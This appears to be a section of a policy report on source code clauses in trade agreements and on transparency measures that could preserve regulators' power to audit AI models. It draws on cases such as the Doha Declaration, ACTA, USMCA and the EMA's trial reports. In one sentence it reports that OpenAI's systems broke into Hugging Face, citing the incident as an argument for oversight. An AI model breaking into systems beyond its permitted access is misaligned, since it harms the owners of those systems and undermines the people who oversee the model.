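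The developing countries also had leverage, because rich countries wanted to launch a new round of trade talks and the WTO decides by consensus. According to Friel, the developing countries refused to negotiate until the rich countries had accepted the medicines text. Lewis, reporting for the news site SciDev.Net, described an all-night session in which failure to agree on medicines threatened the whole meeting. *The Doha Declaration on the TRIPS Agreement and Public Health*, a law journal article, credits the developing countries with keeping their coalition together, so that the United States and the EU could not outmanoeuvre them. The US government had also helped their case by threatening to bypass Bayer's patent on an antibiotic after that autumn's anthrax attacks.

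The Declaration changed no article of TRIPS. Governments could already license a patented drug to another maker, but many feared retaliation if they did. 't Hoen and colleagues count more than 60 developing countries that then used the treaty's flexibilities to buy generic AIDS drugs on a large scale, 17 of them by issuing licences. The price of a standard first treatment fell to as low as $67 a year. Donors' money and India's lack of patents on medicines until 2005 probably explain much of that fall. 't Hoen ran an organisation that negotiates access to patents, so she had a stake in the campaign's reputation.

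The Declaration is still in effect, but companies and rich countries found ways around it. Bilateral trade agreements added stricter terms, including longer patents and exclusive rights over test data. In 2003, the WTO adopted a system for exporting drugs to countries that could not make their own, but it had been used only once when the South Centre published *Public Health Related Flexibilities in the TRIPS Agreement* in 2018.

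Governments bound by the same source code clause could help AI regulators by issuing a similar declaration that the clause does not prevent safety audits before release. Under the Vienna Convention, a panel must take such an agreement into account when it interprets the treaty, so ministry lawyers would have less reason to advise against an inspection law. But every party to the clause would have to agree, including the developers' home government.

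### The Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement

The United States, the EU, Japan and eight other countries negotiated the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA) outside both the WTO and WIPO, aiming to enforce copyright and trade marks more strictly than TRIPS required. The law professor Peter Yu, writing in The WIPO Journal, called this a "country club" approach, in which a few like-minded governments write rules that others may join later. China and India complained at the WTO in June 2010 that the agreement would upset the balance of TRIPS, but they had no vote on it because they weren't part of the negotiations.

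The negotiators kept their drafts secret, but leaks helped their opponents. WikiLeaks published an early discussion paper in 2008. In March 2010 a nearly complete draft leaked, including an American proposal that mentioned cutting off internet subscribers who repeatedly infringed copyright. The European Parliament voted 633 to 13 that month to demand openness, and the negotiators released an official draft in April. The final text no longer mentioned disconnection, so opponents had narrowed the agreement before anyone signed it.

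Eight countries signed the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA) in October 2011, after three years and eleven formal rounds of negotiation. The EU and 22 of its member states signed on 26 January 2012. By then thousands of people were demonstrating in Poland, and on 11 February crowds marched in cities across Europe. Poland's prime minister suspended ratification, and several other governments hesitated.

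The European Commission replied that ACTA would not change EU law and asked the EU's Court of Justice to check. It was partly right, since some protesters were attacking proposals that the negotiators had already dropped. But the remaining text was vague about what internet companies would have to do, and the Commission had for years asked people to trust a document they could not read.

On 4 July 2012 the European Parliament rejected ACTA by 478 votes to 39, with 165 abstentions. The Parliament had gained the power to block trade agreements only in December 2009 and had never used it before. Some members may have voted no partly to show that they were willing to use it.

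ACTA never took effect because it needed six ratifications and only Japan ratified it. However, the TPP later included some similar enforcement rules.

### Drug exclusivity in the US-Mexico-Canada Agreement

The 2018 text of the US-Mexico-Canada Agreement would have given at least ten years of data exclusivity to biologics, which are medicines made from living cells. American law already gave twelve years, Canada gave eight, and Mexico had no specific term. Drug companies argued that they needed the protection because rivals can design around a patent on a biologic more easily than a patent on an ordinary pill.

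House Democrats objected mainly because the agreement would have stopped Congress from cutting the American term below ten years, and some of them wanted to shorten it. They had won control of the House in November 2018, and the agreement needed an implementing law, so President Trump could not bring it into force without them. He also wanted a trade success before the 2020 election.

The Democrats appointed a working group that bargained with the US Trade Representative for months over medicines, labour, the environment and enforcement. On 10 December 2019 the three governments signed a protocol that deleted the ten-year rule, along with duties to grant patents on new uses of known drugs and to give extra exclusivity for new clinical data. Makers of generic and biosimilar drugs, who had dissented in the advisers' 2018 report, gained from these changes, so the Democrats had part of the industry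 on their side.

The agreement took effect in 2020 without the ten-year rule, and the rule has stayed out. American patients still face twelve years of exclusivity under domestic law. The Democrats kept Congress free to change that law, but it has not done so.

The same legislators had the same veto over the source code clause, but it passed unchanged. Late in the talks, Speaker Nancy Pelosi tried and failed to remove a separate article that shields internet platforms from liability. Drug prices were already a major election issue, and the Democrats had worked on them for months, while few voters had heard of source code clauses.

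The House passed the agreement by 385 votes to 41 and the Senate by 89 to 10. The US Chamber of Commerce later cited this support as congressional approval of the digital rules, as did CSIS's *USTR Upends U.S. Negotiating Position on Cross-Border Data Flows*. But members had to vote on the whole agreement, and most of the public argument concerned labour and medicines, so the votes are weak evidence of what Congress thought about source code.

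### The American withdrawal of October 2023

The case closest to AI was decided without a vote. In 2019 the first Trump administration proposed that the WTO's rules on electronic commerce guarantee free data flows across borders and forbid both local data storage requirements and reviews of source code. On 24 October 2023 the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) announced that it no longer supported proposals that might "prejudice or hinder" domestic debates about data and source code. It wanted to leave "enough policy space" for those debates.

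The US dropped its digital trade demands at the WTO because Trade Representative Katherine Tai wanted Congress to have room to regulate large technology companies (Lawder, 2023). An American official also mentioned anti-competitive behaviour and the right to regulate in the public interest. In December, Tai said that advances in AI had been a wake-up call for her, CSIS reported.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, Representative Jan Schakowsky and ten other Democrats had opposed similar rules in the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework talks with thirteen other countries, mostly in Asia. They warned that technology companies could use the rules to obstruct safeguards on privacy, AI, civil rights, monopolies and gig work. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, argued that corporations had set the digital agenda in trade deals before Congress had worked out its own policy.

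An unnamed American official gave unusually direct evidence that the opposition mattered. *US Retreat From Digital Trade Talks Confounds Attys* (Doherty, 2023) quotes the official as saying that the Asian talks met "a lot of pushback" from groups at home. The USTR therefore paused the digital chapter and later withdrew the WTO proposals to be consistent. Robert Holleyman, a former deputy trade representative, suspected that approaching deadlines also mattered, because staying quiet was easier than working out a new position in a few weeks.

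Business groups and many legislators objected strongly. The Chamber of Commerce said the abandoned rules stopped other countries from using regulation to shut out American companies. Ron Wyden, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Finance Committee, called the decision "a win for China". The committee's Republicans accused the USTR of misleading Congress, and 38 House members, 19 from each party, asked Tai to reconsider. CSIS found little sign that the USTR had consulted other agencies with authority over trade, a fair criticism given how much the policy changed.

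The argument about leaving room for Congress was also weaker for source code than it sounded, because Congress could have ordered inspections of American developers' code even with the clause in place. But to cover foreign developers too, a law would have had to rely on an exception to the clause, and few legislators would want to inspect American models while exempting Chinese ones. The withdrawal did more for regulators in other countries, who would otherwise have lost some of their power to demand code from American companies.

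Kanth (2026), in *MC14*, attributes the lack of a source code clause in the final WTO agreement to the Biden administration, though the clause might have failed anyway in a group that includes China. The second Trump administration then reversed American policy by putting even broader clauses in its ARTs from October 2025, which did not require WTO approval.

Jamieson Greer, now the US Trade Representative, was a lawyer in private practice when he criticized the 2023 withdrawal. He told Doherty that China follows rules only when convenient, and that he valued digital trade rules mainly for stopping "so-called allies like France" from discriminating against American companies. In March 2026, when the WTO failed to renew its ban on customs duties for electronic transmissions, Greer announced that the United States would work outside the WTO with willing partners, according to the Canadian Centre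 for Policy Alternatives.

Tai could withdraw the proposals without a vote, and her successor could bring the rules back the same way. If Congress had passed a law against seeking source code clauses, the new administration would have had to get it repealed or persuade Congress to ignore it.

### Attempts that fell short

Developing countries that resisted TRIPS in the 1980s won exceptions and longer deadlines but could not keep out the treaty's main obligations. They had little public support abroad, and American tariffs could hurt each of them.

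The campaign over Covid-19 vaccines began with far more support. In October 2020 India and South Africa asked the WTO to suspend patents, copyright, industrial designs and trade secrets for vaccines, treatments and tests until the pandemic was under control. More than a hundred governments came to support the proposal, and in May 2021 the United States backed it for vaccines. The EU, Britain and Switzerland resisted. Drug companies argued that factories, materials and expertise were scarcer than patent licences. By 2022 vaccine supply had largely caught up with demand.

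Ministers adopted a narrow decision on 17 June 2022. It made it easier for developing countries to license patented Covid-19 vaccines and export them, but only for five years. Members later failed to agree on extending it to treatments and tests, and no country appears to have used it.

The decision also changed almost nothing about trade secrets. Ministers confirmed that the TRIPS rule on test data does not stop regulators from quickly approving a vaccine made under the decision. But no government gained any new power to obtain a company's manufacturing know-how, which a new producer may need more than the patent. The vaccine campaign could not win access to trade secrets even in a pandemic that killed millions, so AI safety campaigners should not expect access to model weights to be easier to win. They could at least point out that they want to show secrets to inspectors, whereas the vaccine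 campaign wanted to share them with rival manufacturers.

Malaysia's attempt in 2026 to escape its ART differed from the other cases because it depended mainly on an American court ruling. RANE's *Kuala Lumpur Declares Trade Deal Null and Void* (2026) noted that critics at home had called the agreement rushed, lopsided and a threat to sovereignty. In December 2025 the new trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, began to talk about renegotiating it, but he declared it void only after the US Supreme Court's tariff ruling.

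Fulcrum's *Malaysia-US Agreement on Reciprocal Tariffs* calls Malaysia the only partner to make such a declaration. RANE found that neither government had given written notice to end the agreement. Five opposition members of parliament sued over the agreement, and the government asked the court to dismiss the case, according to The Star's *Anwar, govt apply to strike out MPs' suit over US tariff deal* (2026).

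Then the tariff threat returned under another law. *Why Malaysia's 10% US tariff advantage may be short lived* (Yusof, 2026) explains that the country's relatively low rate in July depended on promised reforms against forced labour. Johari told parliament on 1 December that the proposed tariff over excess capacity could bring the total to 28 per cent (Bernama, *US tariff on Malaysian goods could reach 28%, says Johari*, 2026). According to Malaysiakini, the extra tariff could rise to 25 per cent if Washington finds Malaysia's commitments under the ART unsatisfactory, so Johari is relying on the agreement he had called void.

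### What the successes have in common

| Rule | Stage | Opponents | Lever | Result | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIPS, 1986–1994 | Under negotiation | India, Brazil and other developing countries | Refusal to negotiate | Exceptions and delays, but the treaty went ahead | Yes, the exceptions remain |
| Patents on AIDS drugs, 2001 | In force | Patients, health groups, developing countries, generic drug makers | A veto over new trade talks | Companies dropped the lawsuit, and the WTO confirmed governments' powers | Mostly, though bilateral deals weakened it |
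| ACTA, 2012 | Signed, not ratified | Protesters, digital rights groups, European legislators | European Parliament's veto | Rejection by 478 to 39, with 165 abstentions | Yes |
| Ten-year drug exclusivity, 2019 | Signed, not ratified | House Democrats, health groups, generic drug makers | House's veto | Deletion from the treaty | Yes |
| Patents and secrets for Covid-19 products, 2022 | In force | India, South Africa and about a hundred others | Public pressure | A five-year easing for vaccine patents | It expires in 2027 |
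| WTO source code proposal, 2023 | Under negotiation | Consumer groups, some Democrats | Persuading the Trade Representative | American withdrawal | At the WTO, yes, but the US put clauses in its own deals from 2025 |
| Malaysia's ART, 2026 | Signed, not ratified | Malaysian ministers and opposition | A US court ruling against the tariffs | A declaration that the deal was void | No |

The successes of 2001, 2012 and 2019 all depended on a veto over something the other side wanted. In the vaccine campaign, the opponents of change had the veto, because the campaigners wanted to loosen a rule already in force and a few governments could block that by withholding consent. A safety exception will therefore usually be easier to win before a government ratifies a source code clause than after.

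Vivid harm helps explain why legislators and ministers used their vetoes. Patients were dying without drugs that Cipla would sell for a dollar a day, and American families were struggling to pay for medicines. ACTA's opponents could cite no deaths, but millions of young Europeans could imagine losing their internet access. The vaccine campaign showed that such harm isn't enough without a veto. The 2023 withdrawal shows that sympathetic officials can drop a rule even without a well-known victim, but it was the least durable of the four successes.

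Allied states mattered most when the decision was international. No single African government could have held out at Doha, but a legislature in Europe or the United States could stop a treaty without much foreign help.

Support from companies also helped the campaigners. Cipla's offer probably helped the AIDS campaign more than another report about patents would have, because it proved that the drugs could be cheap. Generic drug makers also had a commercial interest in the American changes of 2019. The source code campaign had no equally obvious business ally in 2023.

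### Why famous victories can mislead

People write books about the Doha Declaration but seldom about the trade agreements that added stricter drug rules with little public notice. Anyone who studies only famous victories will find coalitions, slogans and brave legislators, but many losing campaigns had those too. Friel chose to compare Doha, the tobacco treaty and the movement to sell fossil fuel investments to show how weaker groups can win, so her comparison is a good source of tactics but can't be used to estimate how often they work.

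Campaigns against source code clauses have a much weaker known record. At least 35 agreements contain such a clause, and no campaign is known to have removed one after governments signed. The United States left the TPP for other reasons, and the remaining members kept the agreement's source code clause, Article 14.17.

Luck also played a part in the victories. The anthrax scare came weeks before Doha, the European Parliament had a new power to use, and President Trump needed House Democrats in the year before an election. An AI safety campaign could copy every tactic and still lose because it lacked a similar opportunity. But some successes go unrecorded, because a negotiator who drops a clause after a regulator calls has no reason to announce it.

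### Which conditions AI safety now meets

AI safety campaigners can appeal to some bodies with veto power, mostly outside Washington. Congress did not vote on the ARTs, so House members can't repeat what they did in 2019. But Malaysia has not ratified its agreement, and Johari has promised to consult members of parliament first. The European Parliament must consent to the EU's trade agreements, and it rejected ACTA. The annual reviews of the US-Mexico-Canada Agreement may give campaigners another chance, since Congress would probably have to approve any change that required a new American law.

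The harm is less clear than in the medicines campaign, which could name a patient, a drug and the patent that kept the patient from getting it. AI campaigners have no known accident that an inspector would have prevented if a source code clause had not blocked the inspection. OpenAI's systems broke into Hugging Face, which is alarming and easy to understand, but no treaty had stopped an inspector from examining those systems, so the incident is an argument for oversight in general.

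Governments that could be allies have divided interests. The EU can request source code under the AI Act, yet it puts source code clauses in its own trade agreements. Britain is asking the world to agree on human oversight of AI, but it has signed up to several of these clauses. Both could keep the clauses and still help by supporting a wider exception for safety audits, which would also protect their own regulators. Britain's agreement with India already contains most of the wording for such an exception.

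Leading AI developers could be allies. Anthropic and OpenAI already let outside evaluators see some internal material, though neither is known to have asked for a wider treaty exception. If one did, it would weaken the claim that inspections endanger American companies, as Cipla's low price weakened the claim that AIDS drugs had to be expensive. Companies that buy AI systems, such as banks and hospitals, may have a stronger motive to ask for an exception, because they could be liable for faults in systems they cannot inspect.

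The groups that opposed source code rules in 2023 are still the most natural partners for AI safety organisations. AI was only one of their concerns, and some of them want to open code to more people than organisations worried about catastrophic risks would accept. But both need regulators to have access to code, and they could campaign for that together.

Malaysia is the most immediate test, because American officials expect to set its final tariff in the first quarter of 2027. Its negotiators could ask for an exception that covers model weights as well as code, and Washington has already accepted several Malaysian changes to the standard text. But Malaysian exporters will want the negotiators to use their bargaining power on the tariff.

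## Tests of openness: what publishing texts, records and safety data changed

Campaigners can't object to a source code clause they haven't seen, and trade officials usually show their drafts only to one another and to cleared advisers. Over the past two decades, public authorities have released some negotiating texts, officials' emails and drug companies' trial reports, mostly under pressure. In one case, governments closed a process that had been partly open. Comparing conditions before and after each change gives a rough idea of the effects of openness, although other things were changing at the same time.

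### The EU's proposals to the United States

The EU and the United States began negotiating the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership (TTIP) in 2013. The European Commission at first published some position papers but kept its legal proposals confidential. The European Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, whose office investigates maladministration in EU institutions, opened an inquiry in July 2014 and received more than 6,000 emails about it.

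The EU's member governments published their instructions to the negotiators that October, as the European Ombudsman's timeline of the inquiry shows. On 25 November the Commission promised to publish every EU negotiating text it shared with member states and the European Parliament. In January 2015 it released legal texts on eight subjects, the first time the EU had done so during trade talks, according to The Irish Times' *EU publishes negotiating papers relating to trade talks with US*.

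O'Reilly argued that the agreement would affect people much as legislation does, and she warned the Commission about the fate of ACTA. She also thought negotiators would rather learn about problems while they could still fix them. But the Commission would not publish American proposals or joint drafts without American consent. O'Reilly replied that the United States should have to give reasons for secrecy, because its displeasure alone was not enough. EU Reporter noted that the Commission was still trying to persuade Washington when it answered her. The public could read the EU's opening position but could see the emerging compromise only through leaks.

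In September 2015, the EU changed one important proposal, replacing its plan for private arbitration between investors and governments with a plan for a court with appointed judges. However, the Commission had already held a public consultation on investment rules in 2014, which drew about 150,000 replies, so the later release of texts can't fully explain the change. The talks stalled in 2016 and never produced a treaty to compare with the proposals.

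The EU's talks with New Zealand were a better test for source code. In 2018 the Commission published a digital trade proposal with a source code clause, and the agreement signed in 2023 still contains one. Publication gave critics several years to object, but no veto or large audience.

The EU has also been less open in some later talks. *Digital Trade Agreements* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2025), written for the digital rights network EDRi, described the negotiations with Singapore and South Korea as highly opaque. EDRi still had no access to the Korean text in late April 2025, more than a month after the EU and South Korea announced they had finished it.

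### The American 60-day rule

In 2015 the U.S. Congress included several transparency requirements in the law that renewed the fast-track procedure for trade agreements. The president had to notify Congress 90 days before starting talks and publish detailed objectives 30 days before they began. The law also created a chief transparency officer in the Trade Representative's office. Its best-known rule required the president to publish the text of an agreement at least 60 days before signing it.

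Congress enforced these duties by making fast-track treatment conditional on them. The Congressional Research Service's *Trade Promotion Authority (TPA)* (2018) explains that if Congress judged that the president had not met the requirements, it could deny the agreement a quick vote without amendments. This was a serious penalty only for a president who needed that vote.

The US-Mexico-Canada Agreement shows what the rule could achieve. The Trade Representative's objectives, published in July 2017, already included stopping governments from requiring companies to disclose source code. Officials published the agreement's text around the end of September 2018, and the three governments signed it on 30 November. Before the signing, about forty House Republicans objected to a passage on discrimination over sexual orientation and gender identity. The signed version had softer wording and a footnote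 saying the United States did not have to pass a new law.

Publishing the text before signature therefore let outsiders change it, but only because they read it and had votes the president needed. The source code clause was public for just as long and passed unchanged. By that stage, the three governments had also finished bargaining, so a larger change would have meant reopening the deal.

### When the Agreements on Reciprocal Trade became public

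The 60-day rule didn't apply to the ARTs, because the United States concluded them outside the fast-track procedure. The White House published the Malaysian and Cambodian texts on 26 October 2025, the day of signature. The record for the other eight is less complete, but none is known to have had a 60-day public comment period. Public Citizen's *New FOIA Disclosure Reveals Cozy Relationship* says that the public and even Congress knew nothing about what was in each deal until officials announced it as complete.

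American law requires some disclosure after signature. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) explains the main statute, the Case-Zablocki Act. Each month, the State Department must send Congress the text of every binding agreement signed the previous month that does not go to the Senate as a treaty, and explain the legal authority for it. The department must publish this information within 120 days after an agreement takes effect. On its face, the Act covers the ARTs.

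This Act therefore did not require publication on the day of signature, and the administration seems to have chosen to publish then. The duty to publish might never apply to an agreement that never takes effect. The system is also slow, since in March 2026 the State Department's public reports went only as far as October 2025.

The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional and Executive Authority Over Foreign Trade Agreements* (2025) describes an unsettled legal debate over presidents' authority to make trade agreements without Congress's approval. If a court or Congress decided that the ARTs needed a vote, the administration would have a reason to publish the texts of later agreements sooner.

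Thailand is the next test of openness. The White House's *Joint Statement on an Agreement* (2026) reported on 17 November that President Trump and Prime Minister Anutin Charnvirakul had substantially concluded ART. Newsroom America's *US and Thailand Say Trade Talks 'Substantially Complete'* (2026) notes that the short statement contains no tariff rates, product list or effective date. The two governments still have to complete their internal procedures before signing. If they publish the text before then, a Thai regulator could check it for a source code clause while changes are still possible.

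### Emails between officials and lobbyists

The Freedom of Information Act has let outsiders see how American officials deal with companies. In May 2023 *Big Tech's Big Con*, a report from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, presented findings from emails that the campaign group Demand Progress had obtained. The emails ran to 128 pages, according to The American Prospect, and many were exchanges with former trade officials who had become lobbyists.

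In August 2021, Google's Karan Bhatia, a former deputy trade representative, asked Trade Representative Katherine Tai to raise concerns with South Korea's government about a telecommunications bill. Tai agreed the next day to contact her Korean counterparts. South Korea passed the law anyway at the end of the month.

Officials also approached the companies. In early 2022, a deputy trade representative's staff asked a Google official for an "off-the-record" meeting about the Indo-Pacific talks, including their digital part. Warren's report treats this request as evidence that companies were rigging trade rules. The request is good evidence that companies had easy access, but Tai's later withdrawal at the WTO shows that access did not guarantee the result they wanted.

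Earlier emails, from the first Trump administration, give more direct evidence of the drafting. The sociologist Wendy Li, who had once worked in the Trade Representative's office, obtained redacted copies. In them, negotiators exchanged suggestions with lobbyists for Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Amazon on the digital trade text of the US-Mexico-Canada Agreement, according to the Oman Observer's *How the Biden Administration Took the Pen Away*. The trade advisers' 2018 report could not show whether industry had asked for the clause's protection of algorithms, but full, dated versions of messages like these might.

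AI developers may appear in a newer set of records. In July 2025 Public Citizen requested trade officials' communications with technology companies since the start of President Trump's second term. It received nothing and sued in February 2026. Public Citizen's complaint (2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies.

The first batch, more than 200 pages, covers only two months. The companies Public Citizen lists in it include Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Intel and AT&T, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Public Citizen also describes a message of 14 February 2025 in which CCIA hoped to get an issue onto the agenda for a visit by Korean trade ministers and asked for an account of any discussions of digital issues. At least twice, a trade official asked an industry group for its correspondence with foreign regulators and assured it that the United States was pressing the foreign government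 on the group's behalf.

The emails support the claim that technology companies influenced what officials discussed and supplied some of the officials' arguments. Public Citizen's conclusion, that the companies are effectively driving trade policy, goes further than this evidence. The emails arrived nearly a year after the request, when the United States had already signed several ARTs, so nobody could use them to change those texts.

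### The opposing inquiry

Supporters of digital trade rules used the same disclosure law to investigate groups that had opposed the rules. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) requested records of trade officials' dealings with the advocacy groups Public Citizen, the Open Markets Institute and Rethink Trade. It found that Lori Wallach, who runs Rethink Trade, had sent Tai and two senior aides a memo on 19 January 2023 attacking the established digital rules. Nine months later the United States withdrew its proposals at the WTO.

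The memo dealt with source code. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, it wrongly suggested that the rules would stop governments from reviewing code even for a specific investigation. The Chamber is right about the US-Mexico-Canada clause, but its point does not extend to routine audits. The Chamber later obtained 223 pages of exchanges with Warren's office and said officials had repeatedly told her staff about decisions before announcing them.

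Republicans on the House Oversight Committee opened their own inquiry. They asked for a year of correspondence with five advocacy groups, all records of how Tai's office reached its decision, and any messages an aide had exchanged with Wallach on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. The committee suspected an attempt to avoid the law on keeping federal records (House Oversight Committee, 2024). It also asked the groups to preserve their documents (House Oversight Committee, *Comer Requests NGOs to Preserve Docs Related to USTR Decision*, 2024).

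By July 2024 the House Oversight Committee had learned little more. Tai's office had found no sign that the aide had preserved the Signal messages, and it had asked her for any work records only the day before it briefed the committee's staff. Officials confirmed that a month before the withdrawal, a digital trade director had joined a call Wallach requested about the WTO talks, but they would not describe the conversation. The committee complained that nearly all the documents officials supplied were already public or had been released under the Freedom of Information Act.

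The committee assumes in its letters that the groups had undue influence. They probably had some influence, given the timing of the memo and the call and the official's admission that domestic opposition had affected the Asian talks. But advocates, like technology lobbyists, may also have been pressing officials who already agreed with them.

Neither set of records is known to have changed a treaty. They made it easier to see who had talked to whom, and each side used them to accuse the other of secret access. Publishing them may also have led officials to put less in writing, since phone calls leave no documents to release.

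### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, set up a committee in 2022 to write the first binding international treaty on AI. Civil society groups could attend as observers and comment. In January 2023 the committee moved the drafting to a smaller group open only to governments that might sign. Euractiv reported that the United States had asked for this because it did not want outsiders to see its negotiating positions.

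The excluded groups could still attend the full committee's meetings and comment on published drafts. They mainly wanted the convention to cover companies as fully as public bodies, while the United States and some of its allies wanted to limit how far the convention applied to the private sector.

The final text, adopted in May 2024, is a compromise. Its principles apply fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, each government must "address" the risks but can do so through "other appropriate measures" instead of applying the convention's obligations. A country could therefore join without requiring private AI developers to open anything to inspectors.

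The closed drafting group probably did not cause this result, because the United States would have had the same objections with observers present and could have refused to sign. Advocates in the room might have made the result more embarrassing. The group also excluded company representatives, although companies could lobby their own governments.

The convention takes effect three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, ratify it. By mid-2025, the EU and more than a dozen countries, including the United States, had signed it, but none had ratified it. The Council of Europe's treaty office lists any ratifications since then.

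Membership rules can also exclude outsiders from the groups that advise negotiators. In evidence to the House of Lords, Jones, Collins and colleagues reported that only industry had a regular channel for advising the British government on digital trade, through an advisory group that no longer exists. They proposed a group that would include consumer organisations, unions, academics and what was then called the AI Safety Institute. The government would publish a list of the group's members and a summary of each meeting. The group would not have a seat in the negotiations, but it would let AI specialists comment before officials settle their position. The American lawsuits over committee balance sought something similar.

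### The case for closed talks

Negotiators need some privacy to reach a deal. A minister may offer to accept a wider exception for AI audits in return for lower tariffs on cars. If the offer becomes public too soon, carmakers and software firms will start lobbying before anyone knows whether the other country is interested. Officials who bargain in public may also stick to popular positions they would have given up in private. Small countries also have reason to keep talks secret because a powerful partner could exploit any sign of disagreement at home.

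O'Reilly accepted much of this. She agreed that the Commission could keep some documents confidential at sensitive stages, as long as it justified each refusal by the document's contents and the timing of its release.

The argument for secrecy is strongest for a government's fall-back offers. It is weakest for proposals the government has already given to the other side, because secrecy then hides them only from the public. The American system is hard to defend on this point, because its rules have allowed industry advisers to see even fall-back offers. If a few hundred industry advisers can keep such secrets, AI safety specialists with the same clearance presumably could too.

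Joint drafts are a harder case because they show which side is giving way, but they are also where a safety specialist is most likely to find a bad definition. Governments could publish a joint draft at fixed points in the negotiations, with unsettled wording in brackets and no country names. This would keep much of the bargaining private while letting outsiders comment on the wording.

### Drug-trial reports

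Safety data are a closer comparison to AI than trade drafts are. A drug company that wants to sell a medicine in the EU sends the European Medicines Agency (EMA) its clinical study reports, which describe each trial's methods and results in great detail. Until 2010, the agency generally kept these reports confidential.

In 2007, two researchers at the Nordic Cochrane Centre in Copenhagen asked the EMA for the reports on two anti-obesity drugs. The EMA refused, citing the companies' commercial interests, and the researchers complained to the European Ombudsman. After the Ombudsman found against the EMA in 2010, the EMA released the reports and began to give others access on request. In 2014 it decided to publish reports on new medicines without waiting for requests. It published the first of these in October 2016.

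Researchers could then check conclusions that had rested on summaries and journal articles. The best-known case is Tamiflu, a flu drug that governments had stockpiled at great expense. Cochrane reviewers obtained partial trial reports from the EMA and later fuller ones from the manufacturer, Roche. Their 2014 review found that the drug shortened adults' symptoms by less than a day and found no good evidence that it kept people out of hospital. Other scientists disputed parts of the review, but they could now use the same data to make their case.

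Drug companies went to court to stop the releases. PTC Therapeutics, which makes a drug for a muscle-wasting disease, argued that its whole trial report was confidential because a rival could use it to develop a competing product or get one approved. MSD made a similar argument about a veterinary medicine. The EMA had already removed some details from PTC's report, including laboratory methods, batch numbers and discussions of trial design with American regulators.

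The EU's General Court rejected the companies' claims on 5 February 2018, and the Court of Justice dismissed their appeals on 22 January 2020. The judges held that EU law contains no general presumption that such reports are secret. A company must identify the passages it wants to protect and explain how releasing each one would harm it. The harm must be reasonably foreseeable rather than hypothetical. The General Court also rejected PTC's argument that TRIPS Article 39 required a presumption of secrecy.

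The companies had a serious argument. Trials cost a great deal, and a company can't control how rivals in other countries use its published reports. Advocate General Gerard Hogan, an adviser to the Court of Justice, had recommended ruling for them. The judges ruled against PTC and MSD because the companies had not shown which passages were secret or what harm would follow from publication. They did not decide that public health outweighs trade secrets, so a company with better evidence could still win.

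For AI, the most useful part of this reasoning is that the company must justify each redaction. A safety authority could apply the same rule to a developer's test reports and release everything except passages that would help a rival or an attacker. The developer could not withhold a poor result just by calling the whole report proprietary.

But the comparison has limits. The EMA had the reports because no company can sell a new medicine in the EU without submitting its trial results. An AI authority can only release what it has collected, so it would have no test results to publish if a treaty stopped it from demanding them. A report on how a model answered questions about pathogens might also help someone cause harm, which a drug-trial report seldom does. Model weights should not be released on this basis, because no redaction would make them both safe and useful.

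Requests for documents held by the AI Office fall under the same public access regulation that the judges applied to the EMA. But that regulation lets institutions refuse if release would harm public security, without weighing the public interest in disclosure. It also protects investigations, and EU judges have accepted general presumptions of secrecy for some kinds of investigation file. The AI Act adds its own confidentiality duties. A developer's routine safety report would therefore be easier to obtain than the file on an accident, although the public might have more reason to want the accident file.

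In the United States, a nonprofit ethics group has sued for records of what it calls a secret regulatory regime for frontier models, according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. The exemption OpenAI requested for data shared voluntarily with the government could prevent lawsuits like this one from obtaining some records.

Even a strong legal right needs staff to carry it out. The EMA suspended most of its automatic publication in December 2018, when Britain's departure from the EU forced the agency to move from London to Amsterdam, and did not resume it until September 2023.

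### Which measures work early, and which are hard to avoid

The table ranks the five measures from 1 (best) to 5. A measure works early if outsiders can use it in time to change a rule. It is hard to avoid if a government can't escape it just by adopting a new policy or using a different procedure. The rankings are judgements based on a handful of cases.

| Measure | Works early | Hard to avoid | How governments get around it |
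|---|---|---|---|
| A place in the drafting group | 1 | 5 | Move the drafting to a smaller group |
| Publishing opening proposals | 2 | 3 | Drop the policy, or withhold joint drafts |
| Publishing the text 60 days before signature | 3 | 4 | Conclude the agreement outside fast track |
| Releasing officials' emails | 4 | 2 | Delay, redact, or use the phone |
| Releasing safety data | 5 | 1 | Never collect the data, or claim a security exception |

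The earliest measures are generally the easiest to avoid. A government can close a drafting group in an afternoon, while companies fought disclosure by the EMA for years and lost. Safety data come last because a regulator must first have the power to collect them, and by then it is too late for the data to influence the treaty that sets that power.

The 60-day rule would be the easiest of the American measures to strengthen. Congress could apply it to every binding trade agreement, whether or not the president wants a fast-track vote, and bar the agreement from taking effect if officials ignore it. Congress has restricted executive agreements similarly before by forbidding the president to join one without legislative approval. Sixty days is short but gives an AI safety authority enough time to read a source code clause and ask for an exception.
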